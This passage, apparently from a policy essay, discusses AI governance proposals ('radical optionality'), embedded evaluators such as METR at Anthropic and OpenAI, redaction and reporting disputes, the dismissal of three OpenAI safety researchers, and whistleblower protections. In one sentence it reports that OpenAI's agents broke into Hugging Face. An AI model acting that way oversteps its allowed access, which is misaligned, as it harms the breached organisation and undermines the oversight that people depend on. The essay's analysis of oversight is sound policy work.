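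Winter and Bullock would put more effort into preparing the government than into writing the right rules now. They call this "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation in the short term while they build up the staff, information and legal authority to regulate well if the need becomes clear. In LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the announcement from the institute where both of them work, the case depends on four assumptions:

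1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to handle them.
3. A technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

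The practical proposals include confidential reports to government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, definitions that an agency can update, and a "reserve corps" of outside experts for emergencies. Most would be useful whatever happens, just as spare staff and computing power help a company handle a surprise.

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on this. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history is still worth its cost. This may be true of money, but experts are scarcer. Winter and Bullock report that the EU and the United States both struggle to hire qualified people, and routine reports take up time that these specialists could use to investigate something strange.

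Reports are also less useful for fundamental surprises than for situational ones. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months, which is a very light burden. But the companies would mostly have answered the rule's questions, which would have come from the existing framework.

The main weakness of radical optionality is that it means waiting for a clear need before acting. Kolt and colleagues warn that clear evidence may arrive only when action has become much more expensive or no longer works, as with closing borders after an epidemic has spread. Delay may multiply the damage, while the burden of an early precaution often grows only by a steady amount each month.

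Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault in a widely used AI system does $1 million of damage in its first month and twice as much each month after that. The damage over a year is about $4.1 billion. If a precaution that prevents all of it costs $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, it is worth taking even if the fault has only a 3% chance of being real. If the damage instead stays at $1 million a month, the precaution costs ten times as much as the fault. Even with doubling, the damage in the first six months is only $63 million, about the same as the cost of six months of precaution. The regulator can therefore wait a short time for better evidence, provided that it can still stop the fault afterward.

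Acting early requires legal power, and Winter and Bullock deliberately leave broad emergency powers out of their proposals. They believe the US government has already abused such powers in a contract dispute with Anthropic. Their caution is reasonable, but it could leave a government unable to act quickly on a new danger it understands. Narrow powers that expire automatically might let it act quickly with less risk of abuse.

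Critics also worry that a government with more capacity to regulate will regulate too much or too soon. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies. That may restrain an overeager agency, but it does not help if the elected officials themselves abuse the power.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Before anyone can use a power to revise the framework, someone has to convince others that a belief behind it has failed. Developers have the best evidence but a financial interest in the answer, while legislators have authority but usually little evidence. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of Britain's House of Commons, had to ask the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. In her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance*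 (2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

Embedded evaluators could combine good evidence with some independence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they should close the gap between outsiders' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. They should also hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

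Those redactions can be extensive. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's estimate of how much the company's progress had accelerated. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

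Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a reason not to publish the evidence doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private. That seems right in principle, although the committee would need secure storage and someone to interpret the data.

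OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently but work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The scope could matter most after a fundamental surprise, because the people who agreed on it did not know where the trouble would be. METR now works inside both companies, so it can notice a problem they share, but if it holds a mistaken belief, it may miss the same problem at both.

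*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit.

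METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. A company can decline a voluntary check. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose in September not to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. METR can therefore declare that a belief has failed, but it cannot make Anthropic change a rule.

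### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), published on October 2, relayed reports that some of the allegedly shared information may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

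ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" on October 9. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not specify what the three researchers had done.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting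 safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that also made it hard to give evaluators what they needed. Either way, another employee who notices that a safety test no longer works, and does not know exactly what the three did wrong, may decide it is safer not to tell METR.

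The law gives such a person limited protection. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator. EU law protects people who report violations of the AI Act but generally not those who report dangers that break no law, which may well include dangers that lawmakers never imagined. Winter and Bullock point to a better model in American railroad law, which protects workers who report any "hazardous safety or security condition". The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would similarly protect people who report substantial and specific dangers to a government agency.

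### Making rules easier to tighten than to loosen

Lawmakers could separate the duty to examine a rule from the decision to change it. A law could list the evidence that forces an examination, such as two independent measures of the same behavior that disagree, or a formal statement from an embedded evaluator that a test no longer works. The regulator would then have, say, 30 days to publish a decision, and could still open an examination for any other reason. This keeps the flexibility that Kolt and colleagues value and makes it harder to ignore a warning. It would also take staff time, much of it spent on false alarms.

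The rules could tighten by default during the examination. For example, the regulator could stop counting the suspect test as evidence of safety for 90 days, so any decision to release a model would need other evidence. The suspension would end automatically unless the regulator confirmed it and published its reasons.

The disruption from suspending tests depends on how often alarms are false. In the earlier example of a regulator with 40 signposts, about 1.3 alarms a year passed a second check, and 27% of those were genuine. If each led to a 90-day suspension, some test would be out of use for nearly four months a year, almost three of them because of false alarms. That is tolerable if companies have other good evidence but very disruptive if they don't. Competitors might also raise doubts about a test just to delay a rival's release, so whoever triggers a suspension should have to submit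 evidence.

A company could be required to publish its reasons before it loosens its safety framework, instead of up to 30 days afterward as in SB 53. It would name the belief that had changed, give the evidence and include any objections from its own safety staff and embedded evaluators. A regulator would need the power to waive this advance notice when an existing rule is itself doing harm, for instance by delaying an urgent security repair.

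However, companies may promise less if they can't easily take a promise back. Under such a system, Anthropic might never have made its original commitment to pause. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting a legal minimum and requiring notice only for changes that bring a policy closer to it. Companies could then experiment with stricter promises, but they could also drop some of those promises without warning.

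Evaluators need protection too. A contract could prevent a company from ending an evaluator's access for six months after a critical finding, and could list the subjects that employees may discuss with the evaluator without asking permission. A public body with secure facilities could receive every unredacted report. Each measure has drawbacks. A company might be stuck with an incompetent evaluator for six months, and a leak from the public body could give competitors the information that the redactions protected. Companies that fear such leaks might also write less down, leaving evaluators and regulators with worse records of what people believed before a surprise.
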